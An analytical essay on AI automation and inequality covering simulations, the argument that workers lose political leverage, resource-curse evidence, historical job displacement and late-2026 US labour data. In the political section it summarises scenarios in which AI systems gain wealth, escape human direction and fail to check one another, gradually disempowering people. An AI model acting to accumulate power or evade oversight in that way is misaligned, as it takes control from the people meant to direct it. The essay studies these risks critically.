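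| AI Utopia | Competitive markets, moderate tax | Prices fall, inequality stays low and the poorest tenth can buy more |

Wenger concludes that both policies are necessary. Much of this conclusion follows from the formulas he and Claude chose. If incomes before tax stay the same, the tax reduces the income Gini by exactly the fraction t, so a 40 percent tax lowers it from 0.60 to 0.36. In the model, more firms always mean lower markups. The simulation is more informative about how small differences in saving accumulate over time and how redistribution slows that accumulation.

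Wenger's case for competition also depends on his model leaving out the effect of competition on automation. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, more competitors lead to more automation, but in Wenger's the user sets the amount of automation separately, so extra competitors lower prices without eliminating any jobs. A model in which competition both lowered prices and increased automation might show worse results for workers in the "Competition Only" case. Wenger acknowledges other omissions, including wider ownership of capital, tasks that are hard to automate, and jobs for which customers prefer a person.

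### Simulations with thousands of households

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) uses a more detailed method, an agent-based simulation that tracks each of 2,000 households separately over 600 periods. The simulation is also stock-flow consistent, so every payment that leaves one account arrives in another. The share of tasks done by machines rises from half to about 95 percent. Some households persistently earn higher returns than others, with a typical spread of five percentage points, in line with published estimates. Each period, newcomers with little wealth replace 2 percent of households.

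With no government, the wealth Gini rises from about 0.6 to about 0.63. Almost complete automation therefore makes little difference to wealth inequality among households, which is surprising given Trammell and Patel's forecast. This is probably because the model assumes that households are steadily replaced, which keeps breaking up fortunes, and that the spread in returns stays the same however far automation goes. Trammell and Patel expect dynasties to last longer and the richest investors to get better deals. The results changed a great deal when Wossnig varied the spread in returns.

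| Typical spread in returns | Wealth Gini | Wealth held by the richest 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 0.44 | 12% |
| 5 percentage points | 0.63 | 24% |
| 7 percentage points | 0.75 | 39% |

*JaxMARL-BC* (2026) supports the emphasis on returns. It adds unequal returns on capital to a standard simulated economy, which brings the wealth Gini much closer to the 0.6 to 0.8 found in most advanced economies. The simulation is not about AI, but it suggests that models in which everyone earns the same return understate inequality.

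Wossnig also compared policies and found that a wealth tax of 2 percent a year brought the Gini down to about 0.15, while an income tax that paid for a universal basic income left it at 0.58. He acknowledges that the first result is an upper bound on the wealth tax's effect, because households in the simulation hand shares to the state at book value, share prices don't fall, and there are few legal obstacles. Under the wealth tax, the state gradually becomes the majority owner of the economy's capital.

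In another version, a foreign company owns the AI and charges far more than it costs to run. Each year it uses the excess profits, about 13 percent of the host country's output, to buy local businesses, and it ends up with about 70 percent of the country's capital. If the AI's owners live in the country, the capital stays in domestic hands, but the wealth Gini is 0.60, compared with 0.54 under foreign ownership. Measured inequality is lower under foreign ownership partly because the richest owners live abroad. The 70 percent figure is an extreme, since this version has no trade in goods and foreigners can spend their profits only on local assets.

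Bayraktar models a similar leak, in which domestic households receive only part of the profits from automation and the rest goes to owners outside the household sector. Low-paid households can use these profits to make up some of their lost wages only if they own shares.

None of this tests the stall McGrann describes. Wossnig's simulation assumes that the economy always produces as much as it can and that investment absorbs whatever people save, so a shortage of customers is impossible in it, however concentrated wealth becomes.

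Simulations are better at showing which assumptions matter and how they interact. Wossnig varied eight assumptions together and measured how much each contributed to differences in the final wealth Gini. The spread in returns had by far the largest effect, with an index of 0.61, followed by how long a household's good or bad returns last, at 0.24. How strongly people avoid a wealth tax mattered much less. Studying investment returns would therefore help more in predicting inequality than studying tax avoidance.

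The simulation cannot show how likely any of these outcomes is. Wossnig ran each experiment with several sets of random numbers, which shows how much chance affects the simulated results. More runs would not test his assumption that AI companies will be able to charge such high prices. The leading ones were still losing money when he wrote.

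## Whether people without economic leverage keep political power

Even if a few people came to own nearly all the capital, everyone else could still vote to tax them. McGrann's political claim is that this vote would lose its force. His argument has three steps:

1. Rulers and owners give ordinary people rights, schools and decent pay because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
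2. AI removes the need.
3. Rulers and owners therefore stop giving.

The conclusion follows only if governments keep these concessions out of need. A government can grant a concession out of need and then keep it because of law, habit or fear of a revolt. The second step is also a stronger assumption than it seems, because AI would have to replace soldiers and police as well as office workers.

Dario Amodei makes the same argument in the remark McGrann cites, saying that democracy's balance of power depends on the average person having leverage through the economic value they create. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The leverage argument requires much larger job losses, because even 20 percent unemployment would leave four fifths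 of the workforce in jobs and still able to strike, though with less bargaining power.

### Who would end up in control

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. If AI produced the revenue, the first incentive would disappear, and a government would gain nothing by educating workers whom no one would hire. Parents might still want human teachers, but the people with money would have no reason to pay for the schools. Drago and Laine also expect today's hierarchies to become fixed, because talent would no longer help outsiders rise.

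Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse had taken hold if rich countries came to rely on taxes from AI companies about as heavily as Norway or Saudi Arabia relies on oil. Oil supplies about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, while corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent in the average OECD country in 2022.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect the people at the top to lose control too. They describe two ways people keep institutions working for them. One is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. The other is that institutions can't run without people. For example, tax collection depends on most people paying willingly, and a police officer can refuse an order. They think this second kind of influence may matter more, although people rarely notice it because it has never been absent.

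In their account, people can lose political power without anyone seizing it. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means, until their own decisions count for little. Companies that insist on human oversight lose to competitors that don't, and the work becomes too fast and complex for anyone to check. People might remain comfortable while losing their influence. In the worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy boomed.

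Drago and Laine, by contrast, expect people to control the powerful organisations "at least for a while". Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, is closer to Kulveit and colleagues, and worries more about AI systems acquiring wealth than about wealth concentrating among people. The disagreement matters because other people can bargain with human owners, who have rivals, reputations and fears. Nobody knows whether bargaining would work with a network of AI systems that no one fully directs. Historical evidence covers only the case where people stay in charge, because no state has ever run without them.

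### States that live on oil and minerals

The closest existing case is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from oil or minerals and so depends less on taxing its people. Many such countries have grown slowly and remained poor or undemocratic, a pattern that economists and political scientists call the resource curse.

Researchers dispute the political half of the resource curse. In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons may not separate the effect of oil from other differences between countries. They followed countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found that growing reliance on resources did not make them more authoritarian and, in many tests, was associated with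 more democracy. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took over oil fields from foreign companies and kept far more of the money.

That reply fits the leverage argument well, because the argument implies that a government's income from sources other than its citizens should matter most. But it mainly explains why autocrats with oil have stayed in power, and McGrann is worried about democracies. Drago and Laine cite a more directly relevant 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that oil did not have this effect on countries that were already fairly democratic.

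Norway is the best-known of these. It had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Its oil fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine think few countries are governed well enough to copy this. But Norway may be a closer comparison than most oil states for rich democracies facing AI, which would also start with working institutions. The more serious problem is that oil supplies only about 30 percent of Norway's government revenue. The state still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes, so its success doesn't show that democracy survives when a government no longer needs its citizens' work and taxes.

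Some of the gloomier examples are also weak. Drago and Laine point to the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion of unmined minerals and where almost three quarters of people live on less than $2.15 a day. But minerals bring in no revenue until they are mined, and mining supplies only about a third of the government's revenue. Decades of war explain much of the poverty.

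### Need and fear

Two other oil states show that rulers sometimes look after people they don't need. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in both countries one autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the oil money. The comparison is a little unfair, because Equatorial Guinea only began pumping oil on a large scale in the 1990s and its earlier poverty had other causes, but after that the country had enough money to do much better.

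Drago and Laine take these figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who explain the difference by rulers' fear of revolt. Rulers want to keep their power and as much of the money as they can, so they spend on the public when the threat is credible. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion in the south, and most of the other Gulf monarchies also built welfare states under threat. Their citizens now live fairly well, often on government salaries, while foreigners do most of the private-sector work. But those citizens can't vote their rulers out. If AI had the same effect, people might keep an income but lose political power.

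Fear is also central to a leading theory of why elites extended the vote. In "Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?" (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites faced a threat of revolution. Promising higher taxes on the rich would not end the threat, because the crowd could not enforce the promise after going home. Extending the vote gave poorer people lasting control over taxes. On this theory, ordinary people won political power mainly because they could revolt, and their usefulness as workers mattered less.

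This weakens the first step of the leverage argument, because people who had lost their jobs could still frighten a government, and might have more time to do it. But it also makes AI's military uses more important than its economic ones. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* warns that an army of automated drones could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse. It adds that AI could combine widely available data to infer intimate details of every citizen's life. Kulveit and colleagues expect such systems to predict unrest and stop it before it puts pressure on the state. For similar reasons, Drago and Laine doubt that a government's fear of revolt would protect people for long. They add that a regime that makes concessions under threat can return to repression once the threat has passed.

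Changes in weapons have shifted power before. Drago and Laine argue that new technologies shape how societies are organised, and they take an ancient example from McInnes and colleagues. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men. Infantry armies replaced the charioteers, power spread more widely, and inequality fell. But mass armies haven't always helped their soldiers, since Assyrian kings and Roman emperors had them too.

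Oil states give reasonable evidence about what happens when a government stops depending on its citizens' taxes. The outcome varies a great deal, and democracies that were strong beforehand have mostly survived. But oil states give no evidence about a government that doesn't need human soldiers. Their rulers still need people to run the ministries, guard the palace and put down riots, and the foreigners some of them hire can also desert or change sides. Because oil runs out, its owners also have a reason to develop other industries and educate workers for them. Owners of AI, which keeps improving, would have less reason to do that.

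### When owners would pay to keep their customers

Some owners need workers' spending, although the arithmetic of the imaginary country showed that owners as a group don't. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, models a country where owners hold all the political power and disagree about AI because they sell different things. They can either allow AI and tax their own profits to pay everyone a basic income, or block AI and preserve a middle class of skilled workers who buy more than necessities. Saint-Paul calls the second policy "post-Fordism", after Henry Ford, who raised his workers' wages.

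People in the model buy one of each product in a fixed order, starting with necessities, until their money runs out. For each product, one owner controls a modern production method that uses less simple labour but requires a fixed staff of skilled workers. AI replaces that staff, so skilled pay disappears and everyone earns the same wage for simple labour.

Suppose each worker earns $10,000 a year, and each product sells for $100 and costs $50 to make. Workers can afford the first 100 products, so the owner of product 125 has no customers. A 40 percent tax on profits would pay for a basic income of $2,500 a year, and workers could then afford 125 products.

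| Per worker, with AI | No tax | 40% tax on profits |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | $0 | $2,500 |
| Products bought | 100 | 125 |
| Profit on product 50, after tax | $50 | $30 |
| Profit on product 125, after tax | $0 | $30 |
| All owners' profits, after tax | $5,000 | $3,750 |

The owners as a group lose money on the basic income. They pay $2,500 in tax, and workers spend it all on the owners' products, but half of that money covers the cost of making the products. The basic income benefits only owners whose products people could not otherwise afford, at the expense of the other owners.

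If the owner of product 125 could set policy alone, he would choose AI and a 40 percent tax. But the government may not be able to collect that much, because companies hide profits or move them abroad. If it can collect at most 20 percent, workers could buy only 111 products. He would then prefer to block AI, because skilled workers with good salaries can afford what he sells. Blocking AI also has the advantage that companies can dodge a profit tax but must pay the skilled staff they need.

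If owners compete by lobbying instead, the policy that gives them the largest total profit wins, because the owners who gain from it can outbid those who lose. That policy is AI with no basic income. Makers of necessities sell to the whole population either way, so they don't need a middle class. But public pressure can make some redistribution unavoidable, which can turn owners against AI. If blocking AI would leave them with total profits of $4,000 per worker, they would allow AI if they expected a tax below one third and block it if they expected a higher one. The threat of redistribution could therefore save skilled jobs even if no one received a basic income.

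Saint-Paul finds one more case in which lobbying keeps AI out. Some owners may value the survival of their business for its own sake. AI without redistribution would close many luxury businesses, so owners who felt this way would pay a great deal to stop it.

The model therefore gives little reason to expect owners to pay for a basic income out of self-interest. It can't show whether voters would keep any power, because it assumes they have none. It also assumes that people still earn wages for simple labour. If AI took over that work too, workers could spend only what owners had paid in tax, and even fewer owners would gain from paying it. The model leaves out foreign competition, though a country that blocked AI could lose its industries to one that allowed it.

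### Pensioners, votes and rivals

Retired people are a counterexample to the leverage argument. They do little paid work, yet governments in ageing democracies are often afraid to cut their pensions, so people can have political influence without being economically useful. Modern democracies don't make the vote depend on having a job, so people replaced by AI would also keep their legal right to vote. But pensioners have the support of workers, who pay for the pensions, staff the state that counts the votes, and expect to retire one day. That support would be missing in a society where almost no one was economically useful.

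An election also matters only if officials, judges and soldiers carry out its result. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state that no longer relied on its people would find it easier to withdraw their rights, or to keep holding elections while ignoring what voters want. This is possible, but their main example of a state drifting away from its citizens is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes. The evidence suggests that established democracies hold up fairly well when they rely on such income. Cancelling an election would also be conspicuous in a country that had held elections for a century.

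Keeping people comfortable could also become very cheap. If output per person rose tenfold, from $80,000 to $800,000, paying everyone $40,000 would cost only 5 percent of output. Even rulers who cared little about the public might pay that to avoid trouble. Carvalho allows that AI might create a superabundant world with more freedom than people have ever had.

Drago and Laine reply that competition between states would discourage them from supporting their people. Their concern has some merit in an economy where machines build more machines. Suppose two countries start out equal, and one invests half its output and grows by 20 percent a year. If the other invests 45 percent and gives the other 5 percent of output to its people, it might grow by 18 percent. After 30 years its economy would be about 40 percent smaller than its rival's. A country with strong allies or nuclear weapons could accept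 that gap, but one with a hostile neighbour might not. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people live on payments from the state, the state gains economic leverage over them. A policy that protects their incomes may therefore weaken their position as citizens.

Rivalry between powerful people could also help the public, because rivals need allies. Owners who disagree as sharply as those in Saint-Paul's model might compete for voters' support, as long as elections still decided who governed. This protection is weaker if few owners remain. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei himself is uneasy about how quickly and accidentally power has become concentrated in the AI industry. The protection would be weaker still if control passed to AI systems. In a January 2026 essay that Zvi quotes, Amodei warns that such systems may not check one another, because companies train them by similar methods and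 may derive them all from a few base models. A flaw in one could then appear in many at once. Zvi adds that people check each other partly because each person can be in only one place at a time and eventually dies, limits that don't apply to software.

Krugman doubted that AI would cause a general slump, but he worries about its effect on power. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) argues that the danger comes from the society AI is entering. He argues that the damage would probably have been limited in the America of the 1950s or 1960s, which had steeply progressive taxes and strong antitrust enforcement. Today wealth is more concentrated than in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century, and a handful of billionaires have enormous political influence. Their influence helps keep taxes on capital low and protections for workers weak.

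If Krugman is right, ordinary Americans have already lost much of their political influence, even though employers still need workers and the government still needs taxpayers and soldiers. That makes the first step of the leverage argument weaker than its supporters admit, because being needed has not been enough to protect people's influence. Taxes, unions and antitrust enforcement presumably also affected how much influence people kept, and a country could strengthen them before AI replaces many workers. Krugman allows that AI may provoke a backlash against oligarchy. Amodei fears that the economy could get stuck with very fast growth and very high inequality, so a backlash would have the best chance early on, while employers still depend on workers who can strike and governments still depend on soldiers who can refuse to fire.

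## What earlier replacements of labour show

Machines have already taken over most of the work that people did two centuries ago. That history bears on the claims that displaced workers always find other work and that displacing them on a large scale stalls the economy. Kapanadze (2026), in *Robotize this*, gives the usual optimistic account, in which farmhands moved to factories and offices, working hours fell, and world income per person grew fifteenfold in two centuries. This is hard to dispute over the long run, but people who lose their jobs have only the rest of their working lives to recover.

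### Britain's industrial revolution

In the early decades of British industrialisation, output grew faster than pay. *Engels’ pause* (Allen, 2009) named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Most people who started work in 1800 would have been dead or too old to work by the time wages caught up.

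Allen explains the delay by a shortage of capital. The new technology needed a lot of it, so the rate of profit rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth. Owners saved part of these profits and built more factories and machines. Once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages rose in line with output. During the pause, owners' investment replaced spending that workers might have done, as in the growth column of the imaginary country. British mills also sold cloth abroad, so they depended less on British workers as customers. If AI displaced workers everywhere at once, firms could rely less on foreign customers.

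In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey treats slow wage growth during the Industrial Revolution as a warning about AI. He repeats Allen's estimates that output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by 12 percent. Crafts checked these figures against their sources in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020). He found that Allen's own method gives a 39 percent rise in output per worker. The 12 percent wage figure uses an older cost-of-living index, and Allen's own index gives 18 percent. With these corrections, output per worker grew about twice as fast as wages, not almost four times as fast.

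Crafts also disputes that workers' share of national income fell. Calculating that share requires the prices of what the country produces, but Allen had to use the prices of what workers buy. The difference matters because exports such as cotton cloth were quickly getting cheaper. With the better price index, labour's share rises slightly, from 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860, whereas Allen's estimate falls to 44 percent. Profits still took a growing share, but at the expense of landowners.

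If Crafts is right, the industrial revolution is a poor precedent for machines shifting income from workers to owners. It shows how long famous inventions can take to make anyone much richer. On either account, the economy did not stall, since output per worker grew throughout the period. But national averages hide the ruin of some trades, such as hand-loom weaving, where pay collapsed as power looms spread.

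### The decline of farm work

The share of American workers in farming fell from 41 percent in 1900 to 16 percent in 1945, 4 percent in 1970 and 2 percent in 2000. Quartz (2026) says the economy "did not collapse" but "reorganized". Even in the fastest of these periods, the share fell by an average of little more than half a percentage point a year, slowly enough that much of the adjustment could happen as farmers retired and their children took other jobs.

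Those other jobs existed because industries that needed many workers were growing. Between about 1850 and 1870, horse-drawn reapers and harvesters replaced so much hand labour that workers' share of American farm income fell from 33 percent to 17 percent. But industry was expanding, and it paid workers a larger share of its income, 47 percent in 1850 and 55 percent by 1890.

The 1930s may be an exception to the claim that displacement has never stalled an economy. In 2012 Joseph Stiglitz and several colleagues argued that rising farm productivity helped cause the Great Depression. In their account, farm prices and incomes fell, farmers could not afford to move to the cities, and factories lost them as customers. This is close to McGrann's mechanism. Most economists put more weight on bank failures and a collapse in the money supply, which also did great damage in places with few farmers.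 Still, farm decline may have made the slump worse, particularly since farmers could not easily leave for other work.

### Horses and people

Tractors replaced horses more completely than they replaced people. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, pointed out that dividing a steady harvest by a falling number of horses makes each horse look more productive every year, even though horses were becoming less worth their cost. Output per worker can mislead in the same way, because it also rises when machines replace most workers.

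Leontief later compared workers to horses, expecting people to lose their place as the most important factor of production. Unlike horses, people own property, vote and buy things. These differences protect them less than they seem to, because many people own very little, officials can ignore a vote, and owners as a group can do without workers' spending.

The ability to learn other work has probably mattered more. Most working horses were useful mainly for pulling and carrying, so they had little work left once engines did both more cheaply. People left the farms and learned to work as machinists, typists and nurses.

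### New kinds of work

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) used the US Census Bureau's list of job titles to measure how much new work has appeared. The Bureau uses the list to sort people's answers to its questions, and adds a title when enough people report it. Additions include airplane designer in 1950, mental-health counselor in 1970 and wind turbine technician in 2010. They estimate that roughly 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had jobs with titles added since 1940.

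This estimate is uncertain because the Bureau does not publish the number of people with each title. Autor and his colleagues instead assumed that if 5 percent of an occupation's titles were new, 5 percent of its workers had new types of jobs. The same four economists later got access to what individuals had written on their forms. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), they found that 18.3 percent of workers between 2011 and 2023 had types of jobs introduced since 1970. The earlier method puts that share at about a third. If it overstated the share since 1940 by the same proportion, the true figure would be closer to a third than to 60 percent. The error may be smaller over the longer period, though, because older titles have had more time to attract workers.

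New work also goes disproportionately to younger and better-educated people, who are often not the ones who lost the old jobs. Between 1940 and 1980, much of it was middle-paid factory and office work. Since then, most has been in well-paid professions, while people without a college education have increasingly found new work in low-paid personal and health services. New jobs pay slightly more than similar existing ones, probably because few people have the skills at first. The difference is about 5 percent for job titles added since 2000 and has disappeared for those added in the 1970s.

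Displacement seems to have outpaced new work since about 1980. In their earlier paper, Autor and colleagues compared the text of patents with descriptions of occupations. Employment shrank where patents resembled the tasks workers did, and grew where patents improved what workers produced. The losses grew after 1980 but the gains did not. The economists warn that their measures are too rough for a definite conclusion.

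Industry data support the same conclusion. Between 1947 and 1987, automation reduced American demand for labour by about 0.48 percent a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. Over the next 30 years, automation outpaced new tasks, and the net shift of tasks to machines reduced demand for labour by about 10 percent in total. Productivity growth more than offset this, so total wages still grew, but much more slowly than before.

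### What displaced workers lose

These totals don't show what happened to individual workers who lost their jobs. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, followed individuals through Pennsylvania's employment records from 1974 to 1986. They studied people who left an employer between 1980 and 1986 after at least six years there. They concentrated on employers whose workforce had shrunk by more than 30 percent, to exclude most people who had quit or been fired for poor work. They compared these workers' earnings with those of similar people who had kept their jobs.

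Displaced workers' earnings began to fall behind about three years before they lost their jobs, as temporary layoffs became more common. Six years after the job loss, they still earned 25 percent less than they otherwise would have, with little sign of recovery after the third year. Factory workers who found other factory jobs lost about 20 percent, and those who left manufacturing lost 38 percent. Losses were larger around Pittsburgh, where unemployment was high, but the average loss would have been only 30 percent smaller even in a job market as strong as Philadelphia's. Later, workers displaced in Washington State during the Great Recession still earned 16 percent less after five years.

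The Pennsylvania results imply an income replacement rate of about 0.75, or 0.62 for workers who left manufacturing. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use 0.30 in their example. A rate of 0.75 would shrink the over-automation gap in that example from 30 percentage points to 11. But 0.75 is probably too high, because the study includes only people with some earnings in every calendar year. About a fifth of long-serving workers who left their employers never had earnings in Pennsylvania again. Some had retired or moved away, but if all of them had earned nothing, the average rate would be 0.60. Unemployment benefits would temporarily raise that rate.

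### The China shock

Competition from Chinese imports let economists study much faster job losses. China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 3 percent in 1991 to almost 18 percent in 2015. For an American furniture worker, the effect was much like that of a cheap new machine. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compared local areas that faced more of this competition with areas that faced less.

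Between 2000 and 2019, import competition reduced the share of people with manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points, more than half of the total decline. Other jobs made up for very little of this, and 86 percent of the loss carried through to the overall employment rate. Few people moved away, and government payments replaced only a small part of the lost income. House prices and local tax revenues also fell in the areas facing the most competition, which left households and councils with less to spend.

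MIT's *Q&A* with David Autor puts national job losses by 2011 at 2.4 million, including 1 million in manufacturing. Some of the other 1.4 million jobs were at factories' suppliers, and some were presumably at businesses that had lost customers. So something like McGrann's second turn did happen in the hardest-hit towns.

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, used records of individual workers to find out who recovered. After 2010, the affected areas gained more jobs than they had lost, but on average the former manufacturing workers did not recover. They mostly stayed in the area, and many stopped working. The new jobs were in shops, restaurants, clinics and schools, often at low pay, and many went to young people and immigrants entering work for the first time.

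Automation has also hurt the workers it displaced more than those who came after them. After AT&T introduced mechanical switching in a city between 1920 and 1940, the number of telephone operators there fell by 50 to 80 percent within a decade. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that later generations of young women got other jobs, often as secretaries, while many former operators ended up in lower-paid jobs or without work.

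Comparisons between areas cannot show the effect on the whole country, because they miss anything that affected every area. Economic models suggest trade with China gave the United States a small net gain, mainly through cheaper goods. National output grew every year from 2001 to 2007, while factory towns lost jobs. The rest of the country was large enough for its spending to sustain growth, and a housing boom supplied construction jobs for part of that time.

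### Deaths of despair and the dispute over their causes

Case and Deaton reported in 2015 that death rates among middle-aged white Americans had been rising since the late 1990s, while death rates in other rich countries kept falling. Drugs, alcohol and suicide accounted for much of the rise. Case and Deaton blame the slow disappearance of good jobs for people without a college degree, and the decline of marriage, unions and community life that followed, more than any fall in income.

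The studies of Chinese imports support part of this explanation, since deaths from drug and alcohol abuse rose more in areas more exposed to import competition. But Christopher Ruhm estimated in 2018 that worsening economic conditions explained less than a tenth of the rise in drug deaths, and attributed most of it to the supply of drugs. Abby Alpert and colleagues found that overdose deaths grew more slowly in states whose strict prescription rules had discouraged the marketing of the painkiller OxyContin. Germany, France and Spain also lost factory jobs to China without a comparable overdose epidemic.

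Job loss probably made some places more vulnerable, and cheap opioids then killed far more people than unemployment alone would have. The deaths are evidence that losing work can do lasting harm, but they are a poor basis for predicting how many deaths AI would cause by taking jobs.

### How AI could break the pattern

These episodes hurt people and places for decades but, with the possible exception of the 1930s, did not stall a national economy. In each case, however, most of the economy still needed people. AI could change that through its speed, its breadth and its ability to take over new tasks.

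Amodei forecasts 10 to 20 percent unemployment within five years. Even the low end would mean unemployment rising by more than one percentage point a year, about twice the pace at which Americans left farming. Retirement could absorb little of a change that fast. The China shock was also fast, but the 2.4 million jobs lost were less than 2 percent of American employment, and the affected workers still had not recovered after two decades.

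If AI reduced hiring in offices, call centres and shops at the same time, displaced workers would find it harder to get another job. A dismissed furniture worker could apply to a hospital or a warehouse that was hiring. With fewer such openings, workers displaced by AI might recover much less of their pay than displaced workers in Pennsylvania did. A slump could also slow the creation of new work. Autor and colleagues found that fewer new job titles appeared in occupations where Chinese competition had reduced demand. Governments and central banks might respond more strongly to a national slump than they did to the decline of factory towns, but they would also have more lost income to replace.

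AI's ability to take on new tasks is the feature hardest to compare with anything in the past. Tractors could not do the typing jobs that farmers' children moved into. If AI could learn new jobs as quickly as they appeared, as Korinek and Suh suppose AGI would, the past two centuries of people finding other work would be a poor guide to what came next. If it remained unreliable at unfamiliar work, displaced workers could still find other jobs, though the Pennsylvania and China studies suggest that many would never regain their old earnings.

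## What jobs, spending and profits show so far

If AI were already breaking the historical pattern, the dead economy theory implies five changes that economists could measure:

- Employment falls in work that AI can do, and the people who lose it don't find comparable jobs.
- Labour's share of income falls.
- Consumer spending weakens.
- Profits shrink where layoffs are widest, the sign that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose looking for.
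- Income and wealth concentrate among owners, particularly the owners of AI companies.

In early December 2026, American data fit some of these predictions. Young people are losing ground in jobs that AI can do, labour's share of income is low, and owners of AI companies have gained enormously. But unemployment is low and inflation is too high, whereas a shortage of customers would normally raise unemployment and lower inflation.

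### Employment across the economy

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), released on December 4, American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier. Among people aged 25 and over with a university degree, who do much of the office work that AI threatens, the rate fell from 2.9 percent to 2.4 percent.

Hiring was weak, though. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggests that high interest rates and inflation were the reason. Over the previous 12 months, employers had added an average of 67,000 jobs a month, 30,000 of them in health care. Financial firms have cut 129,000 jobs since May 2025. AI can do much of the kind of work these firms do, but interest rates also affect them more than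 they affect most employers.

Slow job growth doesn't have to mean that employers want fewer people, because they can't add many workers if few extra people are looking for work. In his February speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, US Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) noted that job creation and labour force growth had both been near zero over the previous year.

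The fall in unemployment is less impressive than it looks. About as many people had jobs in November 2026 as a year earlier (163.6 million against 163.8 million), but the share of adults working or looking for work fell from 62.5 percent to 61.8 percent. If that share had held steady and no more people had found jobs, unemployment would be about 5 percent. Displaced workers who stop looking for work, as many former factory workers did after the China shock, would lower both the share and the unemployment rate. But the share has hardly moved since January, whereas continuing displacement would keep pushing it down. Retirement and lower immigration are at least as likely to explain the drop.

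### The gap among young workers

The strongest evidence for the theory concerns early-career workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month, at firms that stayed in the records from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

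From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by 4 percent, compared with 6 percent overall.

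Firms have mostly created this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work. Base pay has barely changed.

The 19 percent gap overstates how much work young people have lost, because about half of it comes from growth in less exposed jobs. Someone who can't get hired as a programmer and becomes a care worker instead widens the gap twice, because they lower employment in exposed jobs and raise it in less exposed ones. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms was only about 2 percent lower in June 2026 than in November 2022, while employment of 35- to 40-year-olds grew 11 percent.

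Brynjolfsson and his colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. It is also larger in ADP's records, which overrepresent big firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) point out in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms. AI is probably part of the cause, but nobody has shown how large a part.

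*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that recent graduates' unemployment did not jump in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that 2026 graduates might face their highest unemployment in years. The paper used the government's monthly household survey, and also found no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase.

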